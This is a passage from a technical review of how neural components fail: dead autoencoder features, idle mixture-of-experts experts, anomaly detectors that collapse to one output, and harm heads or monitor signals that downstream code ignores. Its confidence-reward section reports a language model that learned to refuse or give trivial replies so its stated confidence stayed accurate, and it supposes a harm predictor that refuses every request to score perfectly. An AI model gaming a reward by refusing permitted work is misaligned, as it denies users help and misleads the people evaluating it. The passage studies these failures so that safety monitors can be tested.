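Many features are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, a language model, while 72 percent died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. To explain this, they split a feature's input into two parts:

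w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

where μ is the average activity. The first part is the same for every input. If μ is large compared with the variation around it, a feature whose weights point away from μ starts out negative on every input, and no example can switch it on. With γ as the ratio of the size of μ to the size of that variation, they derive the share of features that start out dead in this way as

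Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. That comes to almost nothing at γ = 1, about 20 percent at γ = 5 and 39 percent at γ = 15, with a ceiling of 50 percent. Many SAEs also keep only the k strongest features for each input, and then far more can die, because the same few features always win. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the ranking of death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for the first kind of death and 0.89 for the second.

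This also explains why a popular remedy works only sometimes. The remedy adds a loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed, but this loss also applies a ReLU, so it gives no gradient to a feature that is always negative. Such a feature can recover only if a bias shared by all features gradually learns μ. When Simon and colleagues froze that bias, these features never recovered. Starting the bias at μ removes the problem. In a middle layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75 percent of features ended up dead without any remedy, about 25 percent with the extra loss, and almost none with the bias started at μ. An SAE with 2,048 features and that starting bias captured 100 known biological concepts, while an ordinary SAE four times its size captured 73. Evo1, a genomic model whose activity varies in very few directions, was the one clear exception among the models'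 middle layers. There the team also had to equalize the variance across directions.

The same arithmetic applies to a ReLU layer in a harm head that reads raw hidden states. The risk is probably lower on a language model, since Simon's team trained SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried. Still, subtracting the average hidden state first takes almost no extra work.

High death rates are no longer inevitable in large dictionaries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, only 7 percent of those features were dead, whereas up to 90 percent can die without remedies. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20 percent of features were dead in standard SAEs with 4,096 features, and that constraining the weights from the start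 reduced this to nearly zero without resets or an extra loss term.

A live feature may still be unreliable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features across runs.

### Idle experts

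A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. An expert gets no gradient from tokens that the router doesn't send to it. *Robust Experts* (2025) describes how a feedback loop can develop, in which the experts that the router picks most often early in training improve, so the router picks them even more often, and some of the others may never get a gradient.

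The simplest count is the number of experts that receive no tokens. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of code through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. The median layer had no idle experts, and the worst had one. In a model eleven times larger, with 512 experts per layer, the median layer had one idle expert.

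Training methods that spread the load deserve much of the credit. The standard one adds a balancing loss, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives as

L_aux = n · Σᵢ fᵢ·Pᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four equally used experts, the loss is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If one expert takes everything, it is 4. An alternative drops this loss and instead adds a bias to each expert's routing score, raising it when the expert is underused.

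Neither method is guaranteed to work. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026), raising the weight of the balancing loss from 0.01 to 0.08 changed the distribution in stuck layers by less than 0.05 percent. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes early runs with an unstable router, after which the team switched to a smoother update for the biases. Changing the number of experts per token during training can also help. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that 30 to 32 percent of experts were dead in earlier set-ups, but none of the 1,024 were dead after the model trained with two experts per token and then four. Some of those experts looked idle again when the model was tested with only one expert per token.

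Similar usage counts across experts are also weak evidence that the model needs all of them, because a balancing penalty is designed to even out their use, as *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) points out. Rarely used experts can still matter. According to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), removing the least-used quarter of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered its performance on mathematics by more than 10 percent.

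### Dead detectors and quiet ones

Which experts look idle depends heavily on the text used to rank them. Chen and Yao ranked experts by use and kept the top half. The half chosen using code carried 81 percent of the routing weight for code, but the half chosen using Wikipedia text carried only 38 percent of that weight.

For a safety component, this dependence is the main difficulty. A unit that responds only to requests for help with nerve agents *should* be silent on recipes and homework. Suppose one text in 10,000 is hazardous and a team counts dead units on 1,000 ordinary texts. There is a 90 percent chance that the sample contains no hazardous text, and then even a perfect detector looks dead. The team would need about 30,000 texts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one hazardous text. Adding labelled hazardous examples is far more efficient.

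Including harmful texts in realistic proportions isn't enough for the dormancy score, because the score averages over all inputs. If a unit outputs 5.0 on the 1 percent of texts that are harmful and 0 on the rest, its mean activation is 0.05. In a layer with a mean activation of 1.0, the unit scores 0.05, which is below ReDo's usual threshold of 0.1, so ReDo would keep erasing a working detector. Gradients don't solve this, since a ReLU unit that outputs 0 on harmless text also has zero gradient there. It is better to compute each unit's activity separately on harmful and harmless texts, and to look at its maximum as well as its mean.

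Pruning carries a similar risk. *RAZOR* (2026), which presents a method for removing replaceable experts, warns that removal can change safety-related responses even when overall task performance does not drop. A team that prunes using ordinary text may never test the inputs for which the removed experts mattered.

A detector can also fail to form in a component that has few dead units. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs trained on the activity of the same small chat model, one on web text and the other on chat conversations. It tests how well their features can reconstruct the refusal direction, which is the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless instructions. The chat SAE had a fairly clean feature for the end of a harmful request, and beating that one feature took more than 32 features from the web SAE. General measures showed only a mild difference.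 On chat data, the web SAE explained 75 percent of the variance and the chat SAE 81 percent. Harmful instructions are rare in web text, so a feature for them probably wouldn't have helped the web SAE much in training. The comparison covers only one small model and one SAE per dataset. SAEs trained on general text can still learn useful features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI used an SAE trained on ordinary pretraining documents to study why some fine-tuned models misbehave broadly.

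The most serious limit is that a completely untrained head can pass. With random weights and centred inputs, a typical ReLU unit fires on about half of all texts, so a harm head that never received a gradient would probably have no dead units. The count checks for wasted capacity and can't replace the gradient-flow audit or a test with planted hazardous cases. It can also miss some wasted capacity. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) analyses directions in parameter space along which a model's predictions stop responding, and such a direction can combine many units that are each active.

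A high count of dead units is informative if the sample includes plenty of hazardous texts of every kind the head should catch. Deleting units that output exactly zero on all of those texts would not change the head's score on any of them. A high count still may not matter much, because a head with 40 dead units out of 64 can work well with the remaining 24. If all 64 are dead, the score depends only on the final bias and is the same for every text in the sample.

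## Components that give the same answer to everything

A collapsed component gives nearly the same output for every input. Dead units can cause this, but it can also happen when training works as designed. In that case, gradients reach every parameter, the optimizer applies them, and the loss falls because a constant output does well on it. Such a component passes the gradient-flow audit, and longer training won't help if the constant output minimizes the loss.

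### When harmful examples are rare

Suppose, as before, that 1 percent of the training texts are harmful and the harm head gives every text the same score s. Its average cross-entropy loss is

L(s) = −0.01·ln s − 0.99·ln(1 − s)

If 1 percent of examples are harmful, a head that gives every example the same score s has its lowest average cross-entropy loss at s = 0.01, where the loss is 0.046 + 0.010 = 0.056. With cross-entropy, the best constant score is always the share of harmful examples. A head that learns only its bias can therefore cut its loss by 92 percent, from 0.693 at s = 0.5 to 0.056.

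Accuracy is even more misleading. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the constant head flags nothing and is right 99 percent of the time. On 10,000 texts, a detector that catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 200 false alarms makes 220 mistakes, so its accuracy is 97.8 percent. The constant head scores higher on accuracy even though its AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The rarer the harm, the better a constant looks:

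| Harmful share | Loss of best constant | Accuracy of best constant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.325 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.056 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 99.9% |

The head tends to find the constant first because nearly every text pushes its bias in the same direction. Once the score has settled at the harmful share q, the gradient for the weights w is

q(1 − q) · (average h of harmless texts − average h of harmful texts)

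For q = 0.01, the first factor is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for balanced data, so the signal is about 25 times weaker. It is also noisier, because 72 percent of 32-text batches contain no harmful text.

A linear head on a frozen backbone may give the same answer to everything for a while, but it can't get permanently stuck there, because its cross-entropy loss has no local minimum other than the global one. If the head keeps giving the same answer, training probably stopped too early, weight decay was too strong, or the average hidden states of harmful and harmless texts barely differ. Oversampling harmful texts until they make up half the data strengthens the signal. It also makes the failure easier to see, since the best constant prediction then has a loss of 0.693. After oversampling, the scores no longer match real frequencies, so the team has to choose the threshold again on realistic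 data.

### Anomaly detectors that map everything to one point

Teams sometimes have so few harmful examples that they train a monitor only on normal data and treat anything unusual as suspicious. This increases the risk of collapse, because a constant answer fits every training example.

The best-studied case is Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*. A network φ turns each input x into a list of numbers, and training pulls these outputs towards a fixed centre c. Leaving aside weight decay, the simpler version of the loss is

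L = average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² over the normal training data

The anomaly score of a new input x is the squared distance between the network's output and c, ‖φ(x) − c‖². The network is meant to learn what normal inputs have in common, so that unusual ones end up further from c. But a network that outputs c for every input has a loss of zero, and it also gives every anomaly a score of zero.

Ruff and colleagues proved that three design choices make this solution available:

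- The centre equals the output of a network whose weights are all zero. Setting every weight to zero is then optimal. If training can also move the centre, it would probably end up there.
- A hidden layer has a bias term. Setting that layer's weights to zero leaves only the bias, which is the same for every input, and the later layers can turn it into c.
- An activation function has a nonzero bound, as the sigmoid does. If some feature has the same sign for every input, a large weight on it pushes the unit to its limit every time, and the unit then acts as a bias for the next layer.

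To keep the network from giving the same output for every input, Deep SVDD removes the bias terms, uses leaky ReLUs, and fixes the centre at the average output of a pretrained network before training begins.

These proofs show that a constant solution exists, not that training will reach it. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, using altered photographs as anomalies. At a low learning rate, restoring the biases made little difference. On one test, the AUC was 65.6 percent without them and 66.0 percent with them. At the two higher learning rates they tried, the standard model collapsed to a single point even though it had no biases. Following the three rules is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid collapse.

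The published scores don't show the collapses because, for the higher learning rates, Chong and colleagues report the best model saved before each one, with AUCs between 54.6 and 73.1 percent. They could pick that model because their validation data contained anomalies. A team with only normal data would have seen the loss improve until the collapse.

Most remedies penalize the constant answer or make it impossible. Chong and colleagues tried two. One adds a small layer that must predict random labels, redrawn at every step, which should discourage the outputs from merging. The other penalizes a batch whose outputs vary too little, with a threshold that falls tenfold every three epochs. Networks trained with either method still collapsed at high learning rates. Fixing the variance threshold prevented collapse but could severely hinder learning. *DASVDD* (2021) also requires the network to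 reconstruct its input, which it can't do from a constant. *Flow-based SVDD for anomaly detection* (2021) uses an invertible network, which can't map two different inputs to the same point.

Adding counterexamples is probably the best option for a safety component, since a team can usually find or write at least a few harmful cases. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires normal examples to lie inside a sphere and a few labelled anomalies to lie outside a larger one, so a constant output cannot meet both requirements. In *HyperCore* (2025), a single out-of-class example in a batch makes the loss of the all-zero solution infinite.

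Too strong a remedy can also make a detector's output constant. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a detector for brain images whose loss includes a term that pushes internal representations apart. With too much weight on that term, the images' representations were so far apart that their measured similarity was about zero, and the detector's decision function became a constant. Each location had its own constant, so the anomaly maps still varied from place to place, but they didn't depend on the image. Detecting this failure requires comparing the same location across different images.

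Collapse can also be partial. *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes an intrusion detector trained to place each data point near the closest of eight cluster centres. Between 98 and 100 percent of the points in each task ended up at a single centre. The other seven centres stayed well separated, so a plot of the centres alone would not have shown the collapse.

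### Detectors that get worse as the loss falls

A detector's score can become constant even when its network's output still varies. An autoencoder, for example, learns to reproduce normal inputs, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score. If it learns to copy everything, its outputs vary as much as its inputs, but the error is close to zero for both normal and anomalous inputs.

De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues (2026) study anomaly detectors that give every input the same score in *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization*. Their theory covers detectors that learn to match a target chosen in advance and use the remaining error as the score. They prove that if the loss reaches zero, the score is zero everywhere in the region that the training inputs cover, and the AUC there is 0.5. Some detectors train on normal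 data with added noise, so this region includes places where anomalies lie. Autoencoders and Deep SVDD train on clean data, and for them only experiments support extending the result to anomalies.

On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, detection performance peaked early and then declined over 3,000 epochs while the loss kept falling. From its peak, the AUC dropped by 0.128 for an autoencoder, 0.051 for a detector based on contraction matching, and 0.017 for one based on flow matching. In shorter runs of 100 epochs, covering six detectors and six datasets, Deep SVDD's AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.119 from the best epoch to the last. The smallest of these drops mean little, because the last epoch can never beat the best one, so some gap would appear by chance.

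Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the decline. An overfitted detector would have larger errors on new normal data than on its training data, but the contraction detector's errors on the two differed by a median of only 0.01. Early stopping is an unreliable fix because the best epoch varied more than a hundredfold and depended on the random seed. De Melo Costa and colleagues instead keep the network's prediction close to a weighted average of nearby training targets. Far from the training data, that average can't match the target, so the error grows. All of this work uses tabular data, not language models, but a monitor that scores a backbone's activity by reconstruction error would be the same kind of detector.

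### Uncertainty heads and confidence rewards

Some heads predict how wrong another prediction is likely to be. Chang, De Melo and Lukin (2025) added one to *AHA*, a system that scores the relevance of each frame in a live video. The head predicts a variance v for each frame, and its loss is essentially

(actual error)² / 2v + ½·ln(2πv)

A larger v reduces the penalty for errors but increases the second term of the loss. The best constant v is the average squared error, and Chang and colleagues warn that a head can settle on one high variance for every frame. To prevent this, they subtract from the loss a multiple of the standard deviation of the predicted log-variances in each batch. This term rewards variation whether or not it follows the actual errors, so spread in the predictions is no longer evidence that the head has learned anything.

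Their formula also replaces any negative total with zero. If the average squared error is 0.04, a constant variance of 0.04 gives a loss of about −0.19, which the formula replaces with 0. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the head would stay at the constant despite the extra term.

Lamaakal and colleagues address the same risk in their microcontroller heads by setting a minimum variance and penalizing extreme values, so that a head can't offset its errors by predicting a large variance. The penalty is smallest when every variance equals 1, so weighting it too heavily would also make the head's predicted variance constant.

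A model that reports its own confidence has a further way out, because it can change what it is supposed to predict. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, train a language model to state its confidence s before it answers. For each question they sample a group of answers, compute the fraction p that are correct, and give the reward

−(s − p)²

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, was trained first for correct answers and then on the confidence reward alone. The reward rose while the responses became much shorter. The model had learned to refuse or give trivial replies, with confidence close to zero. When asked for the x that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, which is −2, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context.

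The stated confidence was accurate, since a refusal is never correct, so the model would have scored excellently on calibration tests. Estimating one's chances on a real question is hard, and even a perfect estimate loses some reward because p varies from one group of answers to the next. Refusing avoids both the difficulty and the loss because it makes p zero every time. Li and colleagues avoid this failure by training both abilities together, applying the reward for correctness only to the answer and the reward for confidence only to the stated number. In their main comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 47.9 percent of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 50.2 percent for a model trained only for accuracy.

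If a team rewards a model only for predicting whether its own reply will be harmful, the model could get a perfect score by refusing every request and always predicting "harmless". To notice this, the team needs to measure helpfulness in the same run.

### Gates that never open

A gate can collapse in training or only at its threshold, and the two faults need different repairs. Choi (2025) describes how to tell them apart in *DynamicGate-MLP*, where gates switch off parts of a network to save computation. Each gate computes a probability p from its input, then sets its decision g to 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A penalty on the average p pushes gates toward closing.

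Choi recommends logging the average of both values:

- If p is high but g drops to zero, the threshold is too high.
- If p itself drops to zero, the penalty grew too quickly or the sigmoid was too steep and saturated.
- If the collapse begins when training enters a new phase, the likely cause is that the threshold, the penalty and the target all changed at once.

To prevent collapse, Choi suggests training without the penalty at first and then raising it slowly. The gate's bias can also start at a value that makes p about 0.8 (a bias of 1.39 for an ordinary sigmoid), or training can require at least 5 to 10 percent of gates to stay open. This is practical advice. No experiment isolates each cause, and the networks were small.

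An average over all inputs isn't enough to tell whether a safety gate has collapsed. Suppose the harm head gives harmful texts a score p of 0.6 and harmless ones 0.05, and the gate's threshold is 0.8. The gate never opens, although the head separates the two groups perfectly. If 1 percent of texts are harmful, the average p is about 0.056, which looks like a collapsed gate. Logging p separately for harmful and harmless texts shows that the only fault is the threshold.

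A gate can also be active at a reasonable average rate without responding to the property that matters. In one of Choi's tests, on handwritten digits, about 36 percent of gates were active, but the correlation between this activity and a measure of how hard each image was stayed within 0.007 of zero. That isn't a failure for a gate meant to save computation, but a safety gate that opened on a third of all texts, whether or not they were harmful, would be useless.

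### A severity class that disappeared

Sometimes a component still responds to its input but stops using one of its possible answers. *Where did Controversial go?*, one developer's undated report, describes this in Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small open-weight safety classifier. The original model labels text with one of three severity levels (safe, controversial or unsafe). The developer fine-tuned it three times with LoRA adapters attached to different parts of the network, and all three versions used only two of the levels.

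The developer traced the loss of the class to the training data, which recorded safety as true or false. About 11,000 updates had taught the model that the field has two values. The class disappeared whether the adapters were on the attention layers alone or the MLP layers alone, so the choice of layers wasn't the cause.

Many applications let an operator decide how to treat borderline content, for example by counting "Controversial" as safe. That setting had no effect with the fine-tuned models, because they never produced the label, and the operator would have seen no error message. The version with adapters on the attention layers had the highest recall, but the developer judged it the worst model because much of the gain came with extra false alarms.

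This is a single report about one small model, but the mechanism is simple enough to be credible, and anyone who fine-tunes a classifier with several levels on yes-or-no labels could run into the same problem. Counting how often the classifier assigns each label to varied text, before and after fine-tuning, would reveal the problem, but a test set with the same yes-or-no labels would miss it because it contains no borderline cases.

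### Safety certificates and abstention heads

A loss can also be designed so that a constant output can't bring it to zero. A barrier certificate is a function B that proves a controlled system, such as a robot, can't reach a dangerous state. B must be at most zero at every starting state and above zero at every unsafe state, so it can't be constant. It must also never rise above zero along any path from a starting state. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), a total loss of zero proves that the learned function is a valid certificate, but a harm head's loss gives no comparable proof.

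The guarantee would fail if the condition for unsafe states were "at least zero", because B = 0 everywhere would then satisfy all three conditions. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) rules this out by requiring a margin of 0.001. Even so, the method's second network, which learns how much room each condition has to spare, shrank towards zero in some of the paper's experiments. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) trains with soft penalties, which don't ensure that the result is valid, so it checks the function while the system runs.

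A certificate can also be valid but useless. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) notes that its method can return a function that classifies no state as safe. A controller that obeyed this certificate would have no states in which it could operate. The method therefore tries to enlarge the safe region once it has a valid function. The size of that region is worth reporting alongside the proof.

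Abstention heads have a similar weakness. They determine whether a model should answer or pass a case to a human. Their loss counts only the errors on accepted cases, so they can reduce it by accepting almost nothing. *SelectiveNet* (2019) penalizes a head that accepts less than a target share of cases, and *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) sets a minimum share. *SelectiveNet* also trains a second head on every example, because otherwise the network concentrates on part of the data, often the wrong part, before it has learned useful features.

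A head can meet a target share while giving every case the same weight. During training, the weight is usually between 0 and 1. If the target is 70 percent and every weight is 0.7, the head meets the target exactly, and its error equals the model's average error. At a threshold of 0.5, it would then accept every case. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) points out that such a head never really selects during training, and replaces the weights with yes-or-no decisions that still allow a gradient.

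### Testing for a constant answer

Four measurements catch most collapsed components, and each has a blind spot:

| Measurement | Result for a constant | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores across inputs | Zero | Random weights also produce spread |
| Recall for each class | 100% for one class, 0% for the rest | Needs labelled examples of every class |
| AUC | 0.5 | Ignores the threshold |
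| Loss relative to the best constant | No improvement | Can fail a head that ranks well |

It's better to measure spread before the sigmoid, because scores of 0.0001 and 0.01 look almost identical on a plot from 0 to 1 but correspond to raw values of −9.2 and −4.6. A narrow spread doesn't prove collapse. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to predict, from the question alone, whether the main model would answer correctly. Its outputs tended to bunch around 0.5, yet for the 7-billion-parameter model its AUC was 0.83 on mathematics, the subject it had trained on, and only 0.55 on code.

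A detector with an AUC near 0.5 may still give varied scores that are unrelated to the anomalies in the test, in which case it needs better features or data. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues, Deep SVDD reached an AUC of only 50.8 percent when trained on photographs of birds, but the same design reached up to 75.9 percent on other classes of photograph.

For the last measurement, one computes the loss of the best constant on the same test set and reports

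improvement = 1 − (component's loss / best constant's loss)

With 1 percent harmful texts, the best constant prediction has a cross-entropy loss of 0.056, so a head with a loss as low as 0.050 is only 11 percent better. With 5 percent harmful texts, the best constant has a loss of 0.199, so a head with a loss of 0.150 is 24 percent better. For squared error, the best constant is the average of the labels.

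A useful head can fail this comparison if its probabilities are badly scaled. For example, a head that scores every harmful text at 0.6 and every harmless one at 0.5 has a perfect AUC of 1. But if 1 percent of the texts are harmful, its loss is 0.69, about twelve times that of the best constant. When a head has a high AUC but a higher loss than the best constant, refitting the scale of its scores on held-out examples should lower the loss without changing the ranking.

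## Components whose output nothing uses, and what ablation shows

An ignored component's output has no effect on what the system does, however good that output is. Suppose the harm head in the running example ranks harmful and harmless texts perfectly, but the serving code compares the wrong variable with the threshold of 0.8. The head passes the gradient-flow audit, has few dead units and gives varied, accurate scores, but the gate never uses them.

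Sometimes nobody connected the output to anything that acts on it, as when an application only logs a monitor's scores. The problem is harder to notice when the connection exists but training leaves it unused. Training can't weaken a fixed rule such as "refuse if the score is above 0.8", but if engineers feed the score into a network as an input, the network can learn a weight close to zero for it.

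### Self-monitoring modules in a small agent

Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, studied this problem in a small reinforcement learning agent with no safety component. The agent lives on a one-dimensional ring with five sources of food and two predators. It gains 1 point for eating and loses 5 when a predator catches it. Its core consists of three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next at fast, medium and slow rates. Xie added three modules that monitor this core:

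- A metacognition module outputs a confidence, an uncertainty, a division of attention among the three layers, and a surprise score, which is its error in predicting the core's next state.
- A self-model predicts the core's state five steps ahead.
- A duration module outputs a "felt duration" that adjusts how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

In the first design, which Xie calls the add-on, the total loss includes the prediction errors of the first two modules, each weighted by 0.05. The agent receives the modules' outputs as extra inputs alongside its observations, but it can ignore them.

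The add-on agent has about 37,400 parameters and the agent without modules about 26,700, so size alone could explain an advantage. One control therefore has no modules but a larger core, for a total of 38,649 parameters. Another keeps the modules but trains them on random targets, to see whether any auxiliary loss would do as well. Xie trained each kind of agent with 20 random seeds and scored it by the food it ate per death. These are the results after 50,000 steps:

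| Agent | Standard world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on modules | 1.34 ± 0.82 | 0.90 ± 0.20 |
| Modules with random targets | 1.21 ± 0.76 | 0.98 ± 0.30 |
| No modules | 1.38 ± 1.02 | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| No modules, larger core | 1.33 ± 0.94 | 1.18 ± 0.40 |
| Modules wired into decisions | 1.56 ± 0.90 | 1.08 ± 0.35 |

In the changing world, predators alternate between aggressive and passive phases, 30 percent of the food is poisonous but looks normal, and observations are noisy. The add-on agent never did significantly better than the agent without modules in either world, although self-monitoring ought to be more useful in the changing one.

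The modules' outputs barely varied. In the run that Xie examined most closely, confidence averaged 0.47 over 10,000 steps with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the discount factor stayed between 0.99009 and 0.99027. Across the 20 seeds, confidence's median standard deviation was 0.0024 and the largest was 0.0051. The attention shares varied by less than 0.011, even around deaths.

Xie's explanation is that the modules compute their outputs from the core's own state, so they give the agent no new information, and nothing forces the agent to use them. The choice of losses may also be a reason. As Xie describes them, the metacognition module's only loss is its surprise error. Confidence comes from a separate small network with no target of its own, so that network can learn only through its effect on the agent's behaviour. A sigmoid with small starting weights begins near 0.5, so a steady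 confidence of 0.47 is about what one would expect if the network never trained. The surprise and self-prediction errors both fell during training, so a plot of the auxiliary losses would have looked normal.

### Measuring whether the agent uses a signal

Xie also tested the connection directly. At every hundredth step of an evaluation, the test shifted one module's output by 0.5 and compared the agent's action probabilities before and after. The measure was the KL divergence,

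KL = Σₐ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the original probability of action a and q(a) is the new one. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change. Suppose the agent moves left, stays or moves right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Changing these to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives a divergence of about 0.03, and changing them to 0.502, 0.298 and 0.2 gives about 0.00001.

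In the add-on agent, shifting the confidence by 0.5, about 250 times the signal's normal variation, gave an average divergence below 0.00001. This is good evidence that the choice of action didn't depend on the confidence at that moment, but weaker evidence against delayed effects. The signals enter with the observations and pass through the recurrent core. As Xie describes it, the test recomputes only the final layers, which choose the action, so it could miss an influence that builds up in the core over many steps.

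When this test is used on a safety gate, the shift also has to move the score across the gate's threshold. If the harm head scores a text at 0.05 and the threshold is 0.8, adding 0.5 only raises the score to 0.55. The reply doesn't change, so the divergence is exactly zero even if the gate works perfectly.

### Wiring the signals into decisions

Xie then changed the design so that the agent couldn't bypass the modules. Low confidence now increases exploration, surprise triggers communication between the three layers, and the self-model's predictions go straight into the layers that choose an action.

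In the changing world, this raised the score from 0.90 to 1.08. The effect was medium to large (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread between runs, was 0.62) but fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.06). The new design scored higher on 13 of the 20 seeds. Most of the gain seems to come from the self-model, because wiring in its predictions alone gave 1.04, compared with 0.96 for confidence alone and 0.94 for surprise alone.

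However, the agent with the new wiring scored only 1.08, compared with 1.03 for the agent with no modules (d = 0.15, p = 0.67) and 1.18 for the larger agent without modules. The new wiring also doubled the number of inputs to the action layers, so even the gain over the add-on may come from extra capacity.

A p-value of 0.67 doesn't show that the modules are useless. Based on the spreads in the table, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference between 1.08 and 1.03 runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so the study can't rule out a gain of a quarter or a loss of a sixth. The study does show that a module's training loss can fall while the agent's choices don't depend on its outputs. Xie's advice to put self-monitoring on the decision pathway has much weaker support, since an agent built that way did no better than one without self-monitoring. The experiments also used toy worlds and an agent with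 fewer than 40,000 parameters, so we can't infer much from the effect sizes about a harm head on a large language model.

Ignored modules may do some harm, because their losses still change the layers they share with the agent. In the changing world, the add-on agent did worse than the agent with no modules, though not significantly (p = 0.14). In a two-dimensional world, it scored 0.041 ± 0.015 against 0.057 ± 0.019. Xie reports this second result only as a failure to help, but if the spreads are across 20 seeds, as elsewhere in the study, the gap is about three standard errors. Neither agent had learned much in that world, so the result is weak evidence about competent agents.

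### An accurate head that a robot does without

Xie's agent ignored its confidence signal, but the signal was constant, so the agent may have had nothing worth using. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the output was good. They added an auxiliary head to a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The head predicts where the gripper will next make contact, and its predictions were accurate to within a few pixels.

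The head's own loss can't change the backbone. The head affects the robot only through a bridge, a weight matrix that passes one of the head's internal features to the part of the model that plans movements. When the bridge's weights started at zero, they grew to only a few percent of the size of the main path. In one such model, replacing the head's feature with zeros at test time changed success from 94.8 to 95.6 percent on goal-directed tasks and from 82.6 to 83.2 percent on long tasks. Both changes were within the noise.

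This bridge had a working gradient, unlike a branch whose gate and output weights both start at zero. An and colleagues argue that the bridge stayed small because the planner could already extract the same information from the backbone, so using the bridge would barely have lowered the loss. A harm score passed to a capable language model could easily go unused for the same reason.

Starting the bridge at random values made the planner depend on it. In a preliminary run with a random start, zeroing the feature lowered success on goal-directed tasks by 28 percentage points. With the better of two ways of attaching the bridge, average success was 96.2 percent with a random start and 93.6 percent with a zero start. An and colleagues trained each design only once, so the 2.6-point gain is uncertain, but the 28-point drop is far too large to be noise in the test.

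The model with the unused head beat a model with no head by 4.2 points on goal-directed tasks but did 2.6 points worse on long tasks. An and colleagues suggest that having the head improved training, even though the finished robot didn't need it. There was only one run per design, so chance is a serious alternative explanation. If the head did improve training, removing it from the finished model can't reveal that benefit.

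### Ways to remove a component

Removing a component to see what changes is called ablation. In a running network, the later layers still expect an input, so the experimenter has to put something in the component's place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the usual choices and add one of their own, optimal ablation:

| Method | Replacement for the output | Main drawback |
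|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Zero may be an abnormal value |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs | The average may never occur naturally |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another random input | Brings in information about the wrong input |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | Requires a search for the constant |
| Retraining | None, since a new system trains without the part | Costs at least one more training run |

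These choices can give very different answers. Suppose the harm head's raw score passes through a sigmoid and then into a later layer. Setting the raw score to zero before the sigmoid gives σ(0) = 0.5, a 50% chance of harm, which is a strong warning for an ordinary text. Setting the score to zero after the sigmoid means the text is certainly harmless. Two engineers could therefore run different experiments and both report that they had zeroed the head.

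Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of the component's information about the input, and spoofing, which is the effect of false information introduced by the replacement. Optimal ablation tries to minimize spoofing by searching for the constant that keeps the system's output as close as possible to normal. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because a random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses of the constants it draws from, and that can't be lower than the loss of the best constant.

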